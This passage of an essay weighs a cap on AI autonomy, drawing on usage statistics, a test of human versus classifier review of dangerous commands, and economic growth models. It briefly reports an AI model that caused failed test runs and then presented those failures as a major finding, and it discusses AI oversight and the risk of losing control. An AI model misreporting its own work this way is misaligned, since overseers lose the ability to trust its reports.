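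As AI gets more reliable, liability for ordinary mistakes gives companies less reason to pay people to review its work. Liability is also weakest for the disasters that most worry supporters of a cap, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could pay such claims and price the risk sensibly. A law requiring human approval would avoid both problems, but some companies would pay people to click "approve" without reading.

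Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, argues that AI's unpredictability has slowed its adoption by businesses, which would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. That unpredictability favors the cap for now, since critical work still needs a human overseer. But Albergotti sees that need as a limit on the technology's potential. Customers who value reliability will want an agent that doesn't need watching, and will buy one as soon as it seems good enough.

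### Two records of voluntary restraint

Microsoft came closer than most large companies to endorsing a cap. On November 6, 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build systems that would "tend towards the domain specific", with "real restrictions on autonomy" (Suleyman, 2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*). His example was a diagnostic system that he wrote had solved 85 percent of a medical journal's hardest cases, compared with about 20 percent at most for doctors. He told Albergotti that people would have to give up some capability to stay in control.

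Microsoft's approach showed signs of strain from the start. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the company's 2025 developer conference had celebrated the "age of AI agents". In his essay, Suleyman acknowledged that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. On the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he said that future gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI) and added, "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should".

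At its 2026 developer conference, Microsoft presented seven new models under the same humanist philosophy, including one for coding and its first reasoning model (TechRadar). Suleyman called them "basic building blocks of a superintelligence" and said the company had to be able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. In September, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reported that chief executive Satya Nadella had repeated the commitment to human control. That month the company also invited public comment on a code of conduct for its models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Its website now advertises a coding model as "agentic".

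It is hard to say whether Microsoft has broken its promise, because Suleyman's essay never specified how long a system could act before someone reviewed its work, or which actions would need approval. An obedient agent that stops when told to is arguably under human control, so the company could move from something like a cap to ordinary agents without announcing a change. Microsoft still talks about control, but it also competes in the market for agents.

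Anthropic made a more definite promise in its 2023 safety policy: it would pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that the world might end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers continued.

This was never a cap, and Anthropic was selling agents before and after the change, but the company's argument applies directly to a cap. A developer that keeps the cap alone is in the top right corner of the payoff table, where it gets 1, its rival gets 8, and the public faces an uncapped system anyway. The argument's weakness is that every developer can make it, and if all of them do, they all end up with the outcome each was trying to avoid. A company could instead promise to keep the cap for as long as its main rivals did, but it would need a reliable way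 to know what they were running.

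## Do customers want autonomy?

A company could keep a cap without waiting for its rivals if its customers preferred capped systems. Customers are buying agents in large numbers, but a sale doesn't show which part of the product the customer wanted. Someone who orders a website from an AI may want only the finished site. She may also want the system to choose the layout and colors, because she has no opinion about them. Or she may want it to publish the site and keep updating it without asking her. A cap conflicts only with the third wish, as long as she approves the site before it goes online in the first two cases.

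Most statistics on AI use do not separate these wishes. They also come mainly from companies that sell agents, and each company can describe only its own users.

### What people hand over

The June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) (Anthropic, 2026). Claude decided least when calculating or translating, and most when making apps, games and presentations, which involve many choices that the user never mentions.

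For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in chat or in Cowork, its agent for office work. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people leaving more to Claude on the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

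Those Claude Code users let the system decide much of the post's content, but they could still read it before publishing. A tool that displayed a finished draft would have served them just as well.

Among conversations that all used Claude Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so Anthropic thinks the product probably matters more than the model. Different people may choose different products, which could explain some of the gap. But if Anthropic is right, some of what looks like demand for autonomy is a response to how sellers design their products.

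An older measure in the index classifies conversations as collaboration or delegation. Anthropic found that in November 2025, 52 percent of conversations on its Claude.ai website were collaborative and 45 percent were delegated. Delegation had led slightly in the previous edition, 49 percent to 47. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the collaborative share was 53 percent in February 2026.

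Programmers were moving their work from the website to Claude Code, so these figures don't prove that people were losing interest in delegation. The figures also measure delegation, which is different from autonomy. "Translate this document" counts as delegation, although translation is one of the tasks in which Claude decides least. Customers can therefore want a whole job done without needing an agent.

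In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared newer users with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The longer-term users were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several rounds and much less likely to simply hand it a task. They also had more success, although people who got poor results may have left before Anthropic could count them.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are older. In 2025, its economists and several academics classified a large sample of messages and found that about half asked for information or advice and 40 percent asked ChatGPT to produce something. A capped system could handle nearly all of these requests.

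Business customers delegate more. They often use Claude through its API, which lets their own software call the model, and Anthropic says these uses are far more likely to be directive, with less need for a person to be involved. Sales outreach at least doubled its share of API use between November 2025 and February 2026, as did automated trading and market monitoring. The overall share of API use that was delegated fell sharply over the same months, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how the index classifies workflows, so the drop is weak evidence about what businesses want.

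In a survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 percent of organizations said they used agents for work with several stages, and 16 percent for processes that span several teams. Anthropic sells these agents, and its report presents the shift toward such uses as an opportunity. A person may also check each stage of a process, as in the earlier example of a health ministry developing a drug.

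Revenue also doesn't show whether customers want a tool or an agent, because an ordinary Claude subscription includes both the chat window and Claude Code. The same monthly payment may come from someone who wants either or both.

### How closely people watch agents

The most detailed evidence on supervision is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on Claude Code sessions and about a million actions that customers' agents took through the API. Its basic measure is the turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

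The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so users were probably also becoming more ambitious or more trusting. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate isn't directly comparable to turn length, but Anthropic concludes that people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

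At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned the requests off. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

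When people interrupted Claude, they most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest ones. Many users apparently want to be consulted about the decisions they care about, even if they don't want to approve every command.

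Anthropic also cites two outside studies from 2025. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks any that look harmful. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves. According to Hightower (2026), people had been approving 97 percent of the permission requests. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

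Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a more revealing test, in which people and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands.

| Who was checking | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| People, overall | 143 of 1,053 (13.6 percent) |
| People, early in a session | About 17 percent |
| People, after 50 or more requests | About 5 percent |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89 percent) |

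People blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, so adding a person to auto mode would have made almost no difference.

This experiment tested whether reviewers catch rare, harmful actions, which the medical trials of human-AI teams did not, and the result is bad for a cap that relies on constant approval. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the test covered software commands, which are tedious to read. A cap could require approval less often, at points where the reviewer has time to think. But reviewers who were still fresh missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

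Auto mode is not a safe substitute for a cap, though. It let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and it is itself an AI system deciding what another may do.

### Attention as the scarce resource

The usual explanation for why people stop approving steps is that agents become reliable enough to trust. Another is that people run too many agents to review every step, even if each agent makes as many mistakes as before. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, makes the second argument, that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

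Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. At that ratio, an employee who only supervised could spend ten minutes on each hour of an agent's work. Even in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would take employees half their working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

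Agents also lose time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reported that this waiting caused 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic.

Approving an agent's actions becomes less attractive as a customer runs more agents. If each agent needs 12 minutes of attention per hour, one person can run at most five. Running 20 leaves three minutes for each, which requires dropping most approvals. Someone with a single agent saves little time by dropping them.

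These employees want more finished work than they have time to supervise, but they don't necessarily want agents to have discretion for its own sake. A capped system could meet some of the demand for finished work by bundling its questions, so that a person makes one careful decision a day instead of 100 hurried ones. But the programmer's agent edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and edits the file again. A programmer who had to carry out each step would lose most of the time saved.

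### When the stakes are high

In the February study, Claude rated a sample of agents' actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. These examples are from the extremes.

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
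| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a computer system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

People seem to give agents less autonomy with chemicals and medical records than with meeting reminders. One exception is the riskiest group on the list, which involved hidden code for stealing passwords to software services. It scored 8.0 for autonomy, although Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

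73 percent of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73 percent is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes labeled an action as involving a person when it didn't. But customers may also have people check the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

Difficulty had the opposite effect from risk. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may bring the hardest tasks.

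This is a problem for supporters of a cap, because the tasks that justify building superhuman AI are complex, and many are also dangerous. Customers will keep requiring human approval in hospitals and chemical plants if they supervise according to risk, but if they decide based on the effort supervision takes, they will drop approvals first where mistakes are hardest to notice. Finding security flaws, which is both complex and risky, is already among the tasks with less human involvement.

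Companies will probably stop requiring approval for an AI's routine steps, but still have a person approve the few actions that they can't undo or might have to defend in court. People would then decide whether to make a payment or issue a prescription, while the AI would make the hundreds of choices leading up to it.

### What workers hope for

In the first half of 2025, a Stanford team led by Yijia Shao surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about their tasks. The workers favored letting AI agents take over 46 percent of the tasks. But when asked how much human involvement they wanted, workers in 45 percent of the occupations most often chose an equal partnership with AI.

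Anthropic asked a similar question in the survey it launched in April 2026 and reported in the June index. It asked people what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Over half described working with AI on something meaningful, or still having a career that mattered. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so at least some people wanted both.

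People who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding new work, but this may be because AI enthusiasts delegate more. The sample was also far from typical. About 30 percent of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. After adjusting for occupation, Anthropic found that women delegated less than men and went back and forth with Claude more, so a sample with more women might have delegated less.

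Neither survey directly supports a cap. A worker who wants AI to file her expenses is asking for a limited agent, and even one who wants AI as a partner may be happy to let it act on its own for an hour. Workers resist losing the parts of the job that require their judgment.

Employers also often choose the software their workers use, and they may care more about cost than about whether the work stays meaningful. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs, though they were hiring less, and they often got the most from AI by redesigning jobs and workplaces around it. A company that has reorganized around agents would find it expensive to return to non-autonomous tools, even if its staff preferred them.

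### Work that still needs fixing

Many customers keep people involved because AI models can't yet do the work well enough alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own everyday work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the group's standard for employees on any of the tasks, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

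An earlier round shows why a score of 65 percent doesn't save 65 percent of the labor. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. A manager who accepted the report without checking it would have learned something false. According to the paper, a person would have had to reject or revise every output.

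But Epoch dropped one task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Epoch expects people to hand over more tasks as models reach the standard for each. On this account, human review is mostly a way to fix models' mistakes, and customers will drop it when they no longer need it.

The Remote Labor Index measures finished work more directly, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the test first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent. Some of the improvement came from better software around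 the models.

A client who hires an architect seldom watches her draw. He looks at the plans and decides whether to build. If an AI produced equally good plans, he could judge them the same way, and the AI would not need the power to hire builders or spend his money. For work like this, making AI more reliable raises demand for finished results, but not necessarily for agents.

### Would anyone choose the tool?

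Customers can choose only among the products on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a product page, advertises a model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software autonomously. OpenAI also tells buyers that they can delegate to the model with more confidence and trust its judgment. No company sells an equally capable general model that is guaranteed never to act, so the popularity of agents doesn't show that customers would reject such a model.

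Sellers also choose the default level of autonomy. Before August 2026, people had to change a setting to let Claude Code run freely. Now many users have to change one if they want to approve each action. Anthropic can defend the change with its test results, but statistics collected before and after the change will partly reflect the default rather than what customers want.

A fair test would offer customers the same superhuman model in two versions at the same price. The tool would present the finished work with every step ready for a person to approve, and the agent would carry out the steps itself. Customers should have used both before choosing, since people who have never tried an agent may reject it out of habit. What customers did after choosing the tool would help show why they chose it.

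| What customers do | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| They keep paying for the tool even when the agent is just as reliable | They want to make the decisions themselves |
| They switch to the agent once it makes fewer mistakes | They wanted reliability |
| They buy the tool only where a law or an insurer requires it | They want to meet the requirement |
| They buy the tool and write software that carries out its answers | They wanted an agent all along |

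Only the first would show a lasting market for a superhuman tool, and it would be stronger evidence if those customers paid extra for the tool. The last would be the worst for supporters of a cap, because customers would be removing the cap themselves.

The August change to Claude Code comes close to a test of this kind. Developers on the affected plans can switch back to approving each action, and enterprise customers can decline to adopt auto mode. If a large share of experienced developers went back to manual approval and stayed there for a year, they would be giving up speed they could have had for free.

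## How much growth would a cap give up?

Capping AI at a non-autonomous level might reduce economic growth. The most direct estimate of how much comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from RAND, an American policy research organization. It compares two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", it can also replace them and make more copies of itself.

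### Tool World and Agent World

In both worlds, output depends on capital (such as machines and buildings), labor and technology. Better technology makes every worker more productive. In Tool World, only people count as labor:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Y is output, K is capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. In Agent World, AI agents add to the supply of labor:

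Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of people whose work each agent can do, from 1 to 10.

Technology improves through research, and faster when more researchers work on it:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^0.45

R is the research effort, counted in ordinary human researchers. Sytsma sets λ so that productivity initially grows by 0.9 percent a year. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, agents also do research themselves, and each counts as 1 to 20 people.

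The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys and how many agents that hardware can run. Nobody knows how many agents it will be able to run, so Sytsma tries values that differ by a factor of 1,000. In the model, agents become able to multiply faster than the hardware at some point between 2026 and 2030. Sytsma runs the model 1,000 times, drawing random values for the uncertain quantities each time.

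| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8 percent | 2.0 percent | 5.8 percent |
| Median annual growth | 1.8 percent | 2.0 percent | 4.6 percent |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with Tool World | | 1.00 | 3.55 |

On average, Agent World's output is 3.55 times Tool World's by 2045, but a few runs with explosive growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output is only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. In 2 percent of the runs, agents are so inefficient and hardware so scarce that Tool World grows faster.

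In the model, a partial cap would also give up almost as much growth as a full one. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, they add little to growth. When they make up more than 90 percent, growth eventually takes off, because there are enough of them to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If this is right, allowing a few carefully chosen research agents would recover only a small part of the lost growth.

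Sytsma then estimates that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth a single sum of between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual output to make up for the lost output. This counts lost output only until 2045 and discounts it by 8 percent a year. If Agent World's advantage continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

The lower figure, 1.2, is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. Such a planner values Agent World less because so much of its advantage comes from a few lucky runs. None of the runs includes a disaster, so the only risk they capture is that the boom is small. The chance of losing control of the agents has to be counted separately, as part of what a cap is worth.

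For a temporary cap, the cost of delay is more relevant. Sytsma estimates that enabling agents to start multiplying one year earlier is worth about 60 percent of annual output, with the middle 90 percent of runs ranging from 20 to 380 percent. At the median rate, a two-year delay would cost 1.2 times annual output, which equals the lower break-even figure for forgoing agents until 2045.

### What if the tools were superhuman?

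Sytsma assumes that agents are always safe, that society adopts them without disruption, and that they can replace people in any job. The paper states these assumptions, which favor agents, and presents its results as an upper bound on what agents could add.

The model's treatment of tools is a bigger problem for judging a cap. Even the best tool in the model makes a researcher only 1.9 times as productive. Sytsma bases this limit on studies in which existing AI tools raised productivity by 14 to 60 percent, and describes Tool World as a collection of narrow systems that never reach general intelligence. A cap would allow general, superhuman systems that did not act on their own. The model therefore compares ordinary tools with agents that may be superhuman, so some of the gap in growth is due to ability rather than autonomy.

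Tool World also leaves out most of the help that AI gives to ordinary workers. A tool that lets an electrician finish a repair in half the time has no direct effect on output in the model's equation, where AI matters only through research. If tools made every worker 50 percent more productive, output would rise by about 30 percent (1.5^0.65 ≈ 1.30), and by more once companies invested in more capital.

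Sytsma's research equation can give a rough idea of what a stronger tool would do. The following calculation is an illustration, not one of RAND's results. It keeps the number of human researchers fixed, sets the starting level of technology to 1 and multiplies research output by m from the first day. After 20 years,

A = (1 + 0.55 × 0.009 × 20 × m)^(1 ÷ 0.55)

Without AI, m is 1 and technology reaches 1.19. With a tool that makes researchers ten times as productive, technology reaches 3.49, about 2.9 times the level without AI.

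If capital stayed the same at first, output would be about twice the no-AI level (2.9^0.65 ≈ 2.0). If capital then grew in proportion to output, output would reach about 2.9 times that level. In Sytsma's simulations, Agent World's median growth rate implies output about 1.7 times the no-AI level, while its mean output is 3.68 times that level because the explosive runs dominate the average. A tenfold research tool could therefore match a typical Agent World run, but not the average.

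The result is very sensitive to the exponent on A, which determines how existing knowledge affects new research. The printed equation has an exponent of 0.45, so each discovery makes the next advance of the same absolute size a little easier. But Sytsma's prose describes this effect as a drag on research, which would require a minus sign. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses −2, taken from the same earlier research that Sytsma cites. The table repeats the calculation with each exponent.

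| Research output multiplied by | Exponent 0.45 | Exponent −0.45 | Exponent −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (RAND's best tool) | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 65 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

*Technology after 20 years, as a multiple of the level without AI.*

If ideas get harder to find as quickly as Jones and Tonetti assume, even a hundredfold improvement in research only roughly triples the level of technology. That makes a superhuman tool less valuable, but it would also reduce what agents could add through research, so a cap would give up less growth.

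The calculation makes other assumptions that favor tools. It assumes a tool would make every researcher ten times as productive overnight, which no tool will do. If the tenfold gain arrived after ten years, technology would end up about 1.9 times the no-AI level instead of 2.9. The calculation also ignores that people would have to read the tool's suggestions and run the experiments, and that a system trained without acting might never become good enough to produce such a gain.

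The calculation's most important omission is the work agents could do. If agents supplied nine times as much labor as people, total labor would be ten times as large, and output would rise about 4.5-fold (10^0.65) without any new technology. A tool that invents better machines cannot drive trucks or answer customers' calls by itself. The growth a cap would give up therefore depends largely on how many ordinary jobs agents could do and whether doing them would remove the economy's main limits.

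### Tasks that still need people

Sytsma assumes that an agent can fully replace a person in any task. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that tasks depend on one another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still cannot treat more patients than its nurses can care for. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

Their model measures this dependence with an elasticity of substitution, σ. The lower it is, the less an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP. Output then rises to

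(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times its old level, as long as σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does this for half of all the work people are paid for, which is about a third of GDP.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after infinite automation of a third of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (their main estimate) | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | Infinite |

At their preferred value, unlimited thinking at no cost makes the economy less than 20 percent larger, because the other two-thirds of its tasks limit output. This is the logic of Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. If this is right, banning agents from office work would give up far less growth than Sytsma's averages suggest.

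But the same model also gives a strong argument against keeping a cap for long. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. With a lower elasticity, the estimate is 57 percent. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster.

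These figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines performed in each period. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between machine and human productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to almost zero.

Under a cap, ordinary software and robots could still take over routine tasks, but machines could not take over work that requires them to choose their own actions. People would still have to do that work, and it would increasingly limit growth.

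In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. Whether machines will eventually be able to do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, so a ten-year cap would give up little growth in this scenario.

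If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. A permanent cap would create such tasks. In the simulations where people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

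The model doesn't distinguish between tools and agents, so neither simulation directly measures the effect of a cap. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the model's timing. It expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for.

Weak links may also mean that AI's dangers come before most of its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but that damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology lab. This timing would strengthen the case for a temporary cap, but the cap would have to stop people from misusing the AI's advice as well as stop the AI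 from acting unsupervised.

Most economists expect smaller effects than Sytsma's averages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they predict American growth close to its historical trend by 2030. They see a 14 percent chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress. Even in that case, they expect growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). These forecasts don't separate tools from agents either, but they suggest that a cap would give up much less growth.

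### Who would get the extra income?

A larger economy doesn't necessarily make workers better off. In Tool World, people earn 65 percent of output if employers pay them for what they add to it. Suppose that in Agent World, agents supply nine-tenths of all labor and employers value their work the same way. People then earn a tenth of that 65 percent, or 6.5 percent of output. Even if output is 3.55 times as large, their combined wages are a little over a third of what they would be in Tool World. Governments could tax the owners of the agents and share the proceeds, but workers would depend on governments to do this.

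The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want to avoid this outcome by changing the kind of AI that companies build. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), they distinguish five types of technology: those that make workers faster at their existing tasks, improve existing machines, automate tasks, let less-trained people do expert work, or create new tasks that require new skills. They consider only the last type clearly good for workers. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupations that did not exist in 1940.

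One argument for assistive AI is that an assistant can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as the person using it can spot the mistakes. An automated system has to be nearly flawless, since nobody is there to correct it. One such assistant, made by Schneider Electric, helps engineers and electricians diagnose faulty equipment. It reportedly halved the time engineers spent on maintenance reports, and an engineer can still correct its recommendations.

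This argument applies best to unreliable AI, because a person's corrections help less as systems make fewer mistakes. Acemoglu and his co-authors accept that AI will automate many jobs, and they don't estimate how much growth an economy of AI assistants would produce.

A cap would not guarantee the kind of AI they want. One of their hypothetical examples is a system that uses cameras and sensors to guide untrained people through aircraft repairs, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the work. This system would make mechanics' training worthless and lower their pay. The assistant they prefer would help trained mechanics handle harder repairs. People do the repairs with either system, so a cap on autonomy could allow both.

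The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can reliably make such distinctions. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people an ability may lower the pay of those who already had it. Education does the same, but few people would call universal schooling bad for workers. He also argues that the paper doesn't clearly identify a market failure that would lead companies to build too little assistive AI.

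The wage calculation for Agent World doesn't depend on predicting the effects of a particular tool, which Gans is right to say is hard. When an agent is a perfect substitute for a worker and costs less to run, it limits what the worker can earn. A cap would keep people necessary for more tasks, which should support their wages, but the economy would be smaller than it would be without a cap.

### How much risk is growth worth?

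Putting a dollar value on human life makes Sytsma's break-even figure easier to interpret. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses the common estimate that preventing the death of a 40-year-old American is worth about $10 million. At that value, the survival of 340 million Americans is worth $3,400 trillion, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion. Sytsma's lower break-even figure is about $32 trillion, so on this rough calculation Tool World would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by one percentage point. At the upper figure, it would have to lower the risk by a little over two points. This calculation ignores everyone outside the United States and all future generations.

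Jones's model calculates how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. At 2 or more, well-being never rises above a fixed ceiling, however much income grows.

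In one version, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 1, people should use it for 40 years. They would have a one-in-three chance of dying out, and would be 55 times richer if they survived. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not use the AI at all with either coefficient.

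In another version, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. They should go ahead if

(1 − risk) × well-being with AI > well-being without AI

Without AI, income grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite income at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
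| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

Jones finds the results for coefficients near 1 unappealing, since at exactly 1 people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income. With the higher coefficients he prefers, growth alone justifies only a small risk of extinction. If Tool World grew forever at Sytsma's mean rate of 2.0 percent a year and Agent World at 5.8 percent, Jones's formula with a coefficient of 2 would justify a risk of at most 3.6 percent.

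Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. In Jones's example, AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Caring more about the future can then make people accept even more risk, since longer lives also mean a larger population in every later generation. When Jones sharply reduces the discount rate in the case of infinite income, the acceptable risk at a coefficient of 2 rises from 30 to 91 percent.

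This conclusion depends on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution. He leaves out spending on safety, and acknowledges that delaying the use of AI until the risk is lower may be best. A cap that people can lift later would be one form of delay.

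Jones compares an economy that has powerful AI with one that has none, but a capped economy would still have superhuman advice. The next table adapts his formula to compare autonomous agents with capped AI, using a coefficient of 2. In each row, agents would provide 10 percent growth and halve the death rate. The benefits of capped AI are assumptions, and so is the premise that it would add no risk of extinction.

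| What capped AI provides | Highest extra risk worth taking for agents |
|---|---|
| 2 percent growth and no medical gain | 29 percent |
| 5 percent growth and no medical gain | 27 percent |
| 5 percent growth and half the fall in the death rate | 16 percent |
| 5 percent growth and the whole fall in the death rate | 1.5 percent |

Raising growth under the cap from 2 to 5 percent hardly changes the acceptable risk, but if capped AI matches the agents' medical gains, that risk falls from 27 to 1.5 percent. In the earlier example of the lung drug, autonomy might save only months out of several years. If most medical progress is like that, capped AI could provide nearly all of the gain in lifespan, and the extra growth from autonomy would justify very little added risk. But if the best treatments depend on discoveries that only agents can make, a cap would give up far more than the GDP figures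 suggest.

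## Could a cap be defined and enforced?

A cap reduces risk only if regulators can tell a capped system from an agent and can act before an owner makes a capped system autonomous. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes unusually detailed rules for doing this.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

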